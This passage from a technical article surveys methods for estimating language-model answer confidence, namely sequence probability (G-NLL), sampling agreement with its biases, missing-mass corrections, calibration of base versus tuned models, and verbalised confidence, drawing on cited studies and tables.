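In a simulation with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and strings of two to four tokens, greedy decoding found the maximum in all but one configuration. Those strings are much shorter than a sentence, and a longer string has more steps where the greedy choice can be wrong.

The researchers also prove how many random samples are enough to estimate each quantity. If the strings within 0.5 nats of the most likely one have a total probability of 0.2, fifteen samples are enough to find one of them with 95% certainty. If log-probabilities range over 20 nats, guaranteeing an entropy estimate within 0.5 nats with the same certainty takes about 2,950 samples. Practical estimates need fewer samples than these worst-case guarantees, but the difference between the two explains why an entropy estimate from ten samples can be poor.

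### How G-NLL performed

The main experiment used six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four from the Llama-3.1 series and two from Falcon Mamba. They answered trivia questions, elementary arithmetic problems and questions people had typed into Google, once in short phrases and once in full sentences. G-NLL used only the greedy answer. The five methods compared with it, which all measure entropy over strings or meanings, each used ten answers, sampled at whichever of three temperatures had worked best on separate questions.

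G-NLL had a mean AUROC of 0.721. The next best method, at 0.707, was discrete semantic entropy, which groups the ten samples by meaning and uses only the share in each group. G-NLL scored highest in 13 of the 18 settings, and its lead was statistically significant in five of those. It lost in all three settings for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, which is probably the closest of the six models to a commercial chatbot. On that model's full sentences, it scored 0.562 against 0.600. It also lost narrowly on the full sentences of both Falcon Mamba models.

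Some of G-NLL's lead may come from how the answers were marked. For short phrases, the researchers marked the same answers both by word overlap with a reference answer and with a language model as judge. Averaged over the six models, G-NLL led discrete semantic entropy by 0.019 under word overlap and by about 0.01 under the judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a difference can arise. Sequence probability is lower for long answers, and several overlap measures also give long answers lower marks, so the two can agree because of length alone, whether or not the answer is wrong.

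*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind G-NLL, ranked 14 scores under different ways of marking answers. When the marks were averaged over several language-model judges, G-NLL was among the top three scores in 37.5% of cases, and a length-normalised semantic entropy was among them in 56.2%. Under the marking method most favourable to G-NLL, its share rose to 68.8%. A lead of 0.014 in mean AUROC is therefore too small to establish that one string beats ten samples in general. The experiment that produced this lead does show that a score computed from one string can perform about as well as scores that need ten samples.

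### Strings or meanings

The zero-one score behind G-NLL is the plain 0-1 cost over strings, not the generalised 0-1 cost over answer classes. Herbold and Lemmerich treat exact matching and clustering as different objectives that a user can choose between. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer has little reason to choose exact matching. G-NLL's results are compatible with this for three reasons, although they seem to contradict it.

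AUROC measures only ranking. Taking logarithms of the earlier equation gives

log p(s | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(s | c, x)

If the last term is about the same for every question, sequence probability and class probability rank the answers identically, even if the sequence probability is always a third of the class probability. A near-constant term is plausible for short phrases, where one wording usually dominates, but less so for sentences. G-NLL's mean AUROC was 0.720 for short phrases and 0.617 for full sentences under the same kind of judge, although the sampling methods also did worse on sentences. A user who compares the confidence value with 1 − γ still needs the class probability.

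The rival methods also suffer from sampling noise. If a class has a true probability of 0.55, its share of ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.16, so the share could easily be 0.4 or 0.7. The inequality behind the bound for entropy implies that about 185 samples are enough to put the share within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% certainty. A score computed from the token probabilities of one answer is precise, so it can rank answers better than a noisy estimate of the class probability, even though it measures a slightly wrong quantity.

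The third reason is that the experiment did not include the score derived from the generalised 0-1 cost. The five competing scores were all entropies, which describe the question as a whole. Aichberger and colleagues derive the zero-one score over meanings, which they call the maximum cluster probability, but leave its evaluation to later work. They note that it requires several samples, so it would not reduce computation compared with semantic entropy, and that nobody knows whether an approximation requiring little computation exists.

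One of their side experiments suggests that the probability of the exact string may not be the right thing to measure. They repeated the comparison with beam search, which keeps several partial strings at each step and usually finds a more probable string. With five beams, the AUROC for short phrases marked by word overlap rose for five of the six models, as their theory predicts, but the AUROC for full sentences fell for all six. This is weak evidence because beam search also changed the answers being marked. Still, a more probable sentence may just be a more common way of phrasing an answer that is no more likely to be true.

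No later study appears to have tested the maximum cluster probability under that name, though several have tested similar measures. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defines each cluster's confidence as the sum of its samples' length-normalised values, rescaled so that the confidences of all clusters sum to one. The rescaling doesn't turn those values back into probabilities. Adding the plain sequence probabilities of the distinct strings in a cluster would instead give a lower bound on the class probability, tighter than the bound from any single string.

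Ilia and Aziz included a related score, the rate at which sampled answers do not contradict the candidate. It ranked first in three of their twelve combinations and last in two, while sequence probability ranked first in one. Entropy over strings ranked last in nine. Their results favour scores tied to the candidate answer over string entropy, but do not settle whether it is better to compare strings or meanings.

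### Other scores from a single pass

A sequence probability gives the log-probability of every token the same weight, whatever its position. Xu and colleagues' method, also called TRACE, looks for places where the model's uncertainty briefly rose. At each step it records the probability of the chosen token and the entropy over all possible next tokens. It combines three numbers: an average entropy weighted by position, the highest entropy in any short stretch of the answer, and a length-adjusted sum of the negative log-probabilities. Among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with sharper spikes were wrong more often.

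TRACE had an average AUROC of 0.772 on the four question sets. A second version, TRACE+, uses a similar set of features and fits their weights to answers already marked right or wrong, which raised the average to 0.792. The plain sequence probability had the highest average of the 19 existing scores in the comparison, at 0.758, and it scored higher than TRACE+ on the multilingual questions. Scores that compare several beam-search candidates did best on arithmetic. The choice of score therefore depends on the task, but a user with no marked answers loses little AUROC on average by starting with the plain sequence probability.

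Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, try to reduce computation further. One of their methods uses the model's raw scores for the next token, before they are converted into probabilities, and stops generating once the most informative tokens have not changed for a fixed number of steps. Another predicts uncertainty from the question alone. This can warn a user about a hard question before the model generates an answer, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, so it does not measure confidence in the candidate answer.

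### When reasoning comes before the answer

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The product of all the token probabilities is then useless as a measure of confidence, because it mostly reflects the length of the output. For example, 2,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a product of about two in a billion. Averaging over stretches of the reasoning does not necessarily help. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examined a popular score that takes the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. A small open model generated 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, and ranking the chains by length alone worked at least as well as ranking them by the score. Once Mallappa accounted for length, the score carried no information about correctness.

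The obvious alternative is to score only the tokens of the final answer, but their probabilities depend on the reasoning that precedes them. Write r for a chain of reasoning and a for an answer. The probability of the answer is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r), over all chains r

Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that the answer is 42 and 40% that it is 48. By the end of either kind of chain, the model gives the matching answer tokens a probability of 0.99, although the class probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4. *PiCSAR* (2025) chooses among several chains for one problem by adding each chain's log-probability to that of the answer given the chain. Used as a confidence, the joint probability would be an even looser lower bound on the class probability than the probability of one wording, because it covers only one chain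 leading to the answer.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly with one trained to reason first. For each version, they evaluated two measures of confidence, the probability of the answer tokens and the agreement among ten samples (the share that gave the most common answer). The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the least confident answers first removes errors as fast as possible and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random.

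| Question set | Answer probability, direct | Agreement, direct | Answer probability, reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.525 | 0.120 | 0.223 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.436 | 0.110 | 0.502 |
| Expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) | 0.450 | 0.107 | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.345 | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Answer probability did better than agreement on all four sets when the model answered without reasoning, in line with the G-NLL results, but agreement did better on all four when it reasoned. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 64% without reasoning to 80% with it, while answer probability became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The two versions also differ in training, but prompting the direct version to reason changed the mathematics results in the same direction,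 to 0.219 for answer probability and 0.684 for agreement.

The agreement share is effectively a ten-sample estimate of the largest class probability, so this is a partial test of the class version that Aichberger and colleagues left open. The test covers images, and most of the answers have little room for rewording, so it provides more evidence about averaging over chains of reasoning than about averaging over wordings.

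To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions whose final answer appeared in the chain of reasoning. They blanked out each mention and recomputed the answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 obtained when the model answered without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the apparent confidence therefore came from the model repeating a conclusion it had already written.

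A user of a reasoning model should score the final answer separately from the chain of reasoning and be wary of a high score. If there is enough compute, generating several chains and comparing their answers is better. This doesn't always work. On the pet breeds, agreement between answers also became a worse measure of confidence with reasoning, and accuracy did not improve.

### Who can obtain token probabilities

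Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read every token probability. Nearly all the experiments described here used such models. Users of commercial models see only what the provider's API returns, which has often been less for recent models than for earlier ones.

OpenAI warns in its API reference that support for individual settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. On the company's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that both models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list if the developer also required the output to follow a fixed data format. In the study of image questions, answering without reasoning was also the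 condition in which answer probabilities ranked answers well, so having to switch reasoning off matters less.

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini models and later withdrew them for some. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, in July 2025. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that requests for token probabilities from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until the day of the post, then failed with a message that the model did not support them. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are individual users' reports about particular models, and both companies have released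 newer ones since. A developer who plans to use sequence probability needs to test the exact model, interface and reasoning setting first, and to have a method that works from text alone in case the provider withdraws token probabilities.

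## Confidence from repeated samples

Asking a model the same question several times gives an estimate of a class probability, even if the provider returns only text. A class with a probability of 0.55 supplies about 55 of every 100 answers. Counting the answers in a class therefore estimates the total probability of all the wordings and chains of reasoning that lead to it, without having to list them.

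The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and every other setting.
2. Send the question n times, in separate conversations so that no answer can depend on an earlier one.
3. Group the n answers by meaning.
4. Return an answer from the largest group.
5. Report that group's share of the n answers as the confidence.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, giving Canberra six times, Sydney twice, and Melbourne and Perth once each. The system returns "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.6.

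A user with token probabilities could weight each sampled string by its sequence probability instead of counting each string once. This seems to gain little, since McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two methods give nearly identical class shares on average.

### The largest share is too high on average

For a class chosen in advance, the share of samples that fall in it is an unbiased estimate of its probability. But the procedure chooses the class after counting, which favours classes that happened to come up more often than their probabilities would predict, so the estimate tends to be too high.

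The effect is easiest to see with two equally likely classes. Five answers split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 3–2 with probability 20/32, counting both directions. The average share of the larger group is

(2/32) × 1 + (10/32) × 0.8 + (20/32) × 0.6 = 0.69

although each class has a probability of only 0.50. With ten answers the average is 0.62, and with fifty it is still 0.56.

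The bias is large only when the leading classes are close. For ten answers and two classes, the averages are:

| True class probabilities | Average share of the largest group | Average true probability of the class returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column is the one that matters to a user, because the confidence should be the probability of the class that contains the candidate answer. In the second row that probability averages 0.55 rather than 0.60, because the less likely class sometimes has the most samples, so the reported share is 0.10 too high. Users tend to consult a confidence score when they are unsure about an answer, which is often when the classes are close in probability.

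### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) remove this bias by splitting the sample. They use one block of answers to find the largest class, then take that class's share of a separate block as the confidence. Because the second block played no part in choosing the class, this share is an unbiased estimate of the class's probability.

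Wang and colleagues point out that this estimate is also biased, in the other direction, as an estimate of the probability of the *most likely* class. With class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and five answers in each block, the first block yields the likelier class 68% of the time, and the held-out share averages 0.54 instead of 0.60. But 0.54 is the right average for a user deciding whether to accept the returned answer, because it is the average probability of the returned class.

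The main drawback of splitting is that each half has fewer answers. Choosing from all ten answers would have picked the likelier class 73% of the time. The held-out share of five answers also has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with about 0.16 for the share of a fixed class among ten. Wang and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over ten random splits of the same sample, but the winning class can differ between splits, so on close questions the average may mix the shares of different answers. A user who can draw more samples can avoid this by choosing the answer with one batch and measuring its share in a fresh one.

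The researchers also prove that both biases shrink exponentially with the number of sampled answers, n, when one class is well ahead, but only in proportion to 1/√n when the two leading classes are nearly tied. For an exact tie between two classes, the excess in the largest share is about 0.40/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

#### Results on commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested both estimates on five commercial models from early 2026. The models answered short factual questions (SimpleQA), expert-level questions from many disciplines (Humanity's Last Exam) and questions about obscure people and things (PopQA). Each model answered every question 50 times, and GPT-5.4 grouped the answers by meaning.

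The measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which divides confidence into ten equal ranges and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each, weighted by the number of answers in that range. The table gives the ECE of the held-out share, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.179 (0.336) | 0.452 (0.101) | 0.261 (0.399) |
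| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.345 (0.482) | 0.440 (0.205) | 0.389 (0.505) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.172 (0.609) | 0.523 (0.151) | 0.307 (0.508) |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 0.349 (0.229) | 0.584 (0.069) | 0.302 (0.409) |
| Mistral Large | 0.512 (0.260) | 0.675 (0.053) | 0.474 (0.389) |

The held-out share had a lower error than the largest share in all 15 combinations, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. On questions where the two leading classes were within 0.14 of each other, the improvement was about 0.05. The remaining errors are many times larger than the improvement, so the bias from choosing the largest class explains little of these models' overconfidence.

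The lower error is also weaker evidence for the method than it looks. When a model is overconfident, any change that lowers its confidence tends to reduce the ECE, whether or not it brings the estimate closer to the true class probability. Wang and colleagues found a band of moderately close questions on which the held-out share has the lower ECE, but that ECE is further from the one the true class probabilities would give. The better argument for holding out part of the sample is that it gives an unbiased estimate for the answer returned.

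### Answers the sample never produced

If all ten answers agree, the largest share and the held-out share are both 1, but the class probability may still be lower. A class with probability p produces ten matching answers with probability p¹⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.74. Ten matching answers are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any class probability from 0.74 up.

By the same calculation, a user with γ = 0.1, who wants a confidence of at least 0.9, needs 29 matching answers to rule out a lower class probability at the 5% level. A user with γ = 0.05 needs 59. This standard is strict because it ignores how common high class probabilities are. If every value from 0 to 1 were equally common before sampling, the average class probability after ten matching answers would be 11/12, or 0.92.

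#### Estimating the missing mass

The total probability of all classes that did not appear in the sample is called the missing mass. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects and want to know how many species they have not yet seen. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also carries Alan Turing's name, needs only the number of classes that appeared exactly once:

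estimated missing mass = (classes seen once) / n

In the sample about Australia, Melbourne and Perth each appeared once in ten answers, so the estimated chance that another draw would reveal a new class is 2/10 = 0.2. The reasoning is that any of the ten answers could have been drawn last, and only Melbourne or Perth would then have revealed a new class.

The same count gives an estimate of the total number of classes, kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number of classes in the sample and f₁ is the number of classes seen once. Here the estimate is 4 × 10/8 = 5.

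Researchers have used these estimates mainly to correct semantic entropy, the entropy over answer classes, which is too low on average when the sample misses some classes. Ten answers give an entropy of at most 2.3 nats, reached when all ten fall in different classes, whereas a hundred equally likely classes have an entropy of 4.6 nats. A standard correction from ecology multiplies each class's share of the sample by one minus the missing mass. It then divides each class's contribution to the entropy by the chance that the class would appear in a sample of that size, which gives rare classes more weight to make up for similar ones that the sample missed.

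The formula for the missing mass fails at both extremes. If no class appears exactly once, the estimate is 0 and the shares are left uncorrected. If every answer is different, the estimate is 1, every corrected share is 0 and the corrected entropy is undefined. To address this, McCabe and colleagues compute a second estimate of the number of classes from how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other. Their hybrid method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the entailment-based one alone if all answers differ. It then scales the shares by the fraction of classes that appeared in the sample. This scaling treats the fraction of classes seen as the fraction of probability seen, which is exact only if the classes are equally likely.

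The approximation still worked well. McCabe and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. They compared entropy estimates from ten answers with a reference value computed from a hundred answers and their token probabilities. The hybrid method had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Its error was between about a third and two thirds lower than the uncorrected estimate's. For Gemma 3 on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

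McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing mass differently. If the true class probabilities were known, the expected missing mass would be

Σ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, over all classes k

since a class contributes its probability pₖ if all n draws miss it. SENECA starts from a trial value m for the missing mass. It scales the observed shares by 1 − m, divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen classes, and puts these probabilities into the formula. The estimate is the value of m that the formula returns unchanged. For the ten answers about Australia, assuming one unseen class, that value is about 0.13, lower than the 0.2 from the classic formula.

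In simulations with ten draws and more than ten classes, the typical error of the plain entropy estimate ranged from 0.81 to 1.39 nats, depending on the type of distribution, while SENECA's ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. This gain largely disappeared when McCabe and Huang used entropy to detect wrong answers from five language models on six question sets. SENECA and four other entropy estimators all had a higher combined AUROC than semantic entropy, but differed from one another by at most about 0.0006. A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily rank questions better. McCabe and colleagues had already found that the estimated number of classes detected wrong answers better than any of their entropy estimates did.

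These corrections have two limitations for a user who needs a confidence. First, they do not help when all the sampled answers agree. McCabe and Huang prove that SENECA's missing mass is then 0, because the sample contains no other class. Second, the scaling step should not be applied to the confidence itself. A class with a probability of 0.6 supplies 60% of the answers on average, however many rare classes the sample misses, so multiplying Canberra's 0.6 by 0.8 to get 0.48 would make the estimate too low on average. The missing mass is better used as a warning that the sample is too small to show the range of the model's answers.

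### Agreement and the chance of being right

As the number of samples grows, the share of a class converges to the probability that the model gives that answer, which can be far from the probability that the answer is correct. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 on SimpleQA, measured by the share of the largest class, but its accuracy was 0.482.

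Matta and colleagues distinguish a model's credence, which is the probability the model assigns to each answer being correct, from its generation distribution, which is how often it produces each answer. Uncertainty in the credence comes from limited knowledge of the world, whereas variation in the generated answers comes from random choices between tokens. They make explicit the assumption needed to treat one as the other. This *sampling-faithfulness assumption* is that the two distributions are the same at the temperature used.

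It is doubtful that the assumption holds in general, because an answer's share of the samples depends on the temperature. If a question has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, then at a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become proportional to their squares, and the leading answer's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. At a temperature near 0, it rises to almost 1. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, so at most one of these numbers can equal its credence. Reading a share as an answer's chance of being right requires that the share match the model's credence and that the credence be calibrated.

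Matta and colleagues tested whether the shares could come from any consistent set of beliefs. They drew 16 answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model at a temperature of 0.5. One test used questions that need two facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Answering this correctly should be no more likely than answering the easier question that names the director, but in 31% of cases the confidence was higher for the harder question. In another test, rewording a question changed the confidence by 0.163 on average.

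Some of this inconsistency is sampling noise. If a class has a true probability of 0.6 under both wordings of a question, its shares in two separate samples of 16 differ by about 0.14 on average. Likewise, if the true confidence were equal for the harder and the easier question, noise would often put the harder one ahead. The 31% therefore reflects sampling noise as well as any incoherent beliefs, and both affect a user who draws 16 samples.

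The shares ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.825 on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. But their calibration error was 0.251, measured as a root mean square over 20 ranges of confidence. As with the commercial models, agreement is informative about correctness but is often too high to compare directly with 1 − γ.

### Why some models are calibrated without trying

Results are very different for base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text and have not been turned into assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that the share of samples in the largest answer class is usually close to that answer's accuracy in these models. They call this property semantic calibration and propose a mechanism for it.

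#### The proposed mechanism

Pretraining minimises the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, over the tokens of the training text. A model might give its leading answer class a probability of 0.7 on a certain group of questions but be correct on only 60% of them. Scaling down the probability of every string in that class so that the class total becomes 0.6, and scaling up the rest, would lower the average penalty on those questions by 0.023 nats. Training could therefore have lowered the penalty by correcting such overconfidence.

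Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the leading class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on the leading class's probability, can lower the average penalty. The theorem holds for any way of grouping strings into classes, including by meaning.

The researchers assume that training finds whichever of these adjustments are easy for the model to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token. To do that, it needs some internal estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is to end up with each answer. The researchers prove that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model has such an estimate at every step, but they don't prove that the model will learn the adjustment during training.

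The mechanism leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, because they can predict their answers before generating them. Chain-of-thought reasoning may break calibration, because a model often cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. Training with human preferences or other rewards may also break it, because the objective is no longer a proper score. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on, for example, a set of common misconceptions, where the training text is often wrong.

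#### What the experiments found

The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K (school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of reasoning. The models answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE.

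Across more than 650 experiments, only the base models answering directly were reliably well calibrated. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, and neither did their size or accuracy. The results for three Qwen3 models on the competition-level problems show the contrast:

| Model size | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruction-tuned, short | Instruction-tuned, sentence | Instruction-tuned, reasoning |
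|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of about 0.95 is possible only if the model gives nearly the same answer every time and the marker counts nearly all of its answers as wrong. The short-answer figures for the instruction-tuned models may therefore be partly due to a problem with how the answers were formatted or extracted. The rise from about 0.02 to 0.20 when base models reason is harder to attribute to such a problem, since only the style of answer changed.

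Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the chains reached it. If 60% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong answers, the majority answer is nearly always right, but its reported confidence is only 0.6. A user with γ = 0.3 would reject many correct answers. The instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on the school problems but were overconfident on the competition-level ones, so no single correction would suit both.

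Comparing three related 7-billion-parameter Mistral models helps to separate the effects of different kinds of training. The base model was fairly well calibrated, as was a version fine-tuned on example answers using the same logarithmic score as pretraining. A third version, trained with direct preference optimisation to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was clearly less well calibrated.

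Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a school problem alone, how the model's 50 answers would be distributed. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well, and was poorly calibrated where the add-on did poorly, which was mostly with chains of reasoning. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could show in advance where a base model's shares are trustworthy.

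The evidence supports the mechanism as an account of base models, although part of the argument remains a conjecture. Most users, however, work with models that have gone through preference or reward training and often reason before they answer. The theory gives no reason to expect these models to be calibrated, and in Wang and colleagues' results their calibration was poor. Their shares can still provide a good ranking, especially for reasoning models, where Welch and colleagues found that agreement between answers usually worked better than token probabilities. But the shares need checking against marked answers before anyone uses them as probabilities.

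### Settings to choose

#### Number of samples

Researchers commonly sample ten answers, mainly to save compute. Ten are enough for a rough ranking, but the confidence can take only eleven values, and a user who requires 0.95 will accept an answer only if all ten agree. With fifty answers, the standard deviation of a share is at most 0.07.

The clearest sign of too few samples is that a second batch leads to a different answer or decision. Another is a large gap between the largest share and the held-out share, which Wang and colleagues propose as an indicator of difficult questions. It makes sense to draw more answers for such questions than for those on which the first ten agree, but the extra draws should follow a fixed plan. A program that samples until the share passes 1 − γ brings back the upward bias, because it can stop when the share is high only by chance.

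#### Temperature

Sampling at a temperature of 1, with no other restriction on token choice, draws from the distribution the model learned. The calibration results for base models apply to this setting. At a lower temperature, the answers agree more often but are no more accurate overall. If almost every question produces complete agreement, including questions the model gets wrong, the temperature is probably too low. If many answers are garbled or off topic, it is too high.

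Some systems take the samples at one temperature and the candidate answer at another. McCabe and colleagues, for instance, sampled at 1.0 to measure uncertainty and at 0.1 to get the answer they graded. The confidence must then be the share of samples that agree with the candidate, even if more samples agree on a different answer. Because the candidate is drawn separately, its share also avoids the bias that comes from choosing the most common answer among the samples.

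#### Grouping

For numbers and other answers in a fixed form, a program can extract the final answer and compare it directly, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for mathematics. Names and sentences need a comparison of meanings. Either method can split one answer into several groups, which makes the confidence too low and inflates the missing mass by creating false classes of one. It can also merge different answers, which makes the confidence too high. Reading the groups for a few dozen questions reveals both errors, as the same answer in more than one group or contradictory answers in a single group.

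Matta and colleagues exclude refusals and unfinished answers before calculating the shares. If eight of sixteen answers are refusals and the other eight agree, the confidence is 1.0, although only half of the attempts produced that answer. Counting refusals as a separate class would give 0.5. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether the model refuses because it does not know the answer or for an unrelated reason, such as a safety rule. If answers to questions with many refusals are wrong more often than their confidence suggests, excluding the refusals has discarded useful information.

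## Confidence from asking the model

A user can ask the model for a number indicating how likely an answer is to be correct, or ask it whether a proposed answer is true, instead of using token probabilities or repeated samples.

### Two ways of asking

Verbalised confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Matta and colleagues ask after the model has answered, by adding a message to the same conversation: "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." They tell the model to write nothing else, and a program reads the number from the reply. Other researchers request the answer and the number together. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." Both methods need only text and at most one short extra reply, so they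 work with any chatbot.

The second method shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks "Is the proposed answer correct?" and tells it to reply with the single word True or False. The program reads the probabilities of these two words as the first token of the reply and rescales them:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. This requires token probabilities, but only at one position in the reply. A user without them could ask the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and count how often the reply is "True". With 100 replies, that share can have a standard deviation of 0.05.

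Neither method needs a list of answer classes, because both involve asking the model only whether the candidate answer is in the correct class. The expected generalised 0-1 cost depends on the probability that it is. Asking the model also suits questions with several right answers, such as the one about Jupiter's moons.

The reply is still generated text. A stated 0.9 is a string the model tends to write at that point, and P(True) is the probability that it writes a particular word. Matta and colleagues note that these methods avoid the sampling-faithfulness assumption but require the model to judge its own knowledge and express that judgement accurately.

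### Numbers stuck near the top

Matta and colleagues applied both methods to the same SimpleQA questions on which they tested sample agreement.

| Measure | Stated probability | Probability of "True" | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Asking the model for its confidence did much worse on both measures. Nearly all the stated confidences were at the extremes of the scale, mostly close to 1, whether the answers were right or wrong. For comparison, a system that always stated 1.0 and was right 22% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.78.

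Cacioli found the same pattern in a preregistered test of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, so a user with γ = 0.05 would accept almost every answer. Recalibration could lower these confidences to match the model's accuracy, but it could not separate right answers from wrong ones with the same stated confidence.

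Asking for one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help. Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, although the models had scored 59–76% with the numeric prompt. The request for a rating disrupted the models' answers, which is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate message. Cacioli tested only small models, with one brief numeric prompt and no random sampling, so the results may not apply to larger models or more elaborate prompts.

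Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results from asking the model for its confidence in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 mostly multiple-choice tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. A single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in science and 0.685 in the humanities, compared with 0.706, 0.666 and 0.633 for agreement between two answers. Agreement among eight answers beat the single stated confidence, but not the average of the confidences stated in the same eight responses.

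Both studies included a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, so the choice of model probably does not explain the conflict. Del and colleagues' prompt encouraged the model to reflect on its certainty, whereas Matta and colleagues' asked only for a number. The tasks also differ, since SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while many of the other questions can be worked out by reasoning. In Estienne and colleagues' comparison on trivia questions, the better way of asking also depended on the model and the score.

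### Testing whether the confidences fit together

If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in different answers should not add up to more than 1. Matta and colleagues turn this into a normalisation test. They group the 16 sampled answers by meaning, average the confidence within each group and add up the averages:

S(x) = Σ (average confidence in class c), over the sampled classes c

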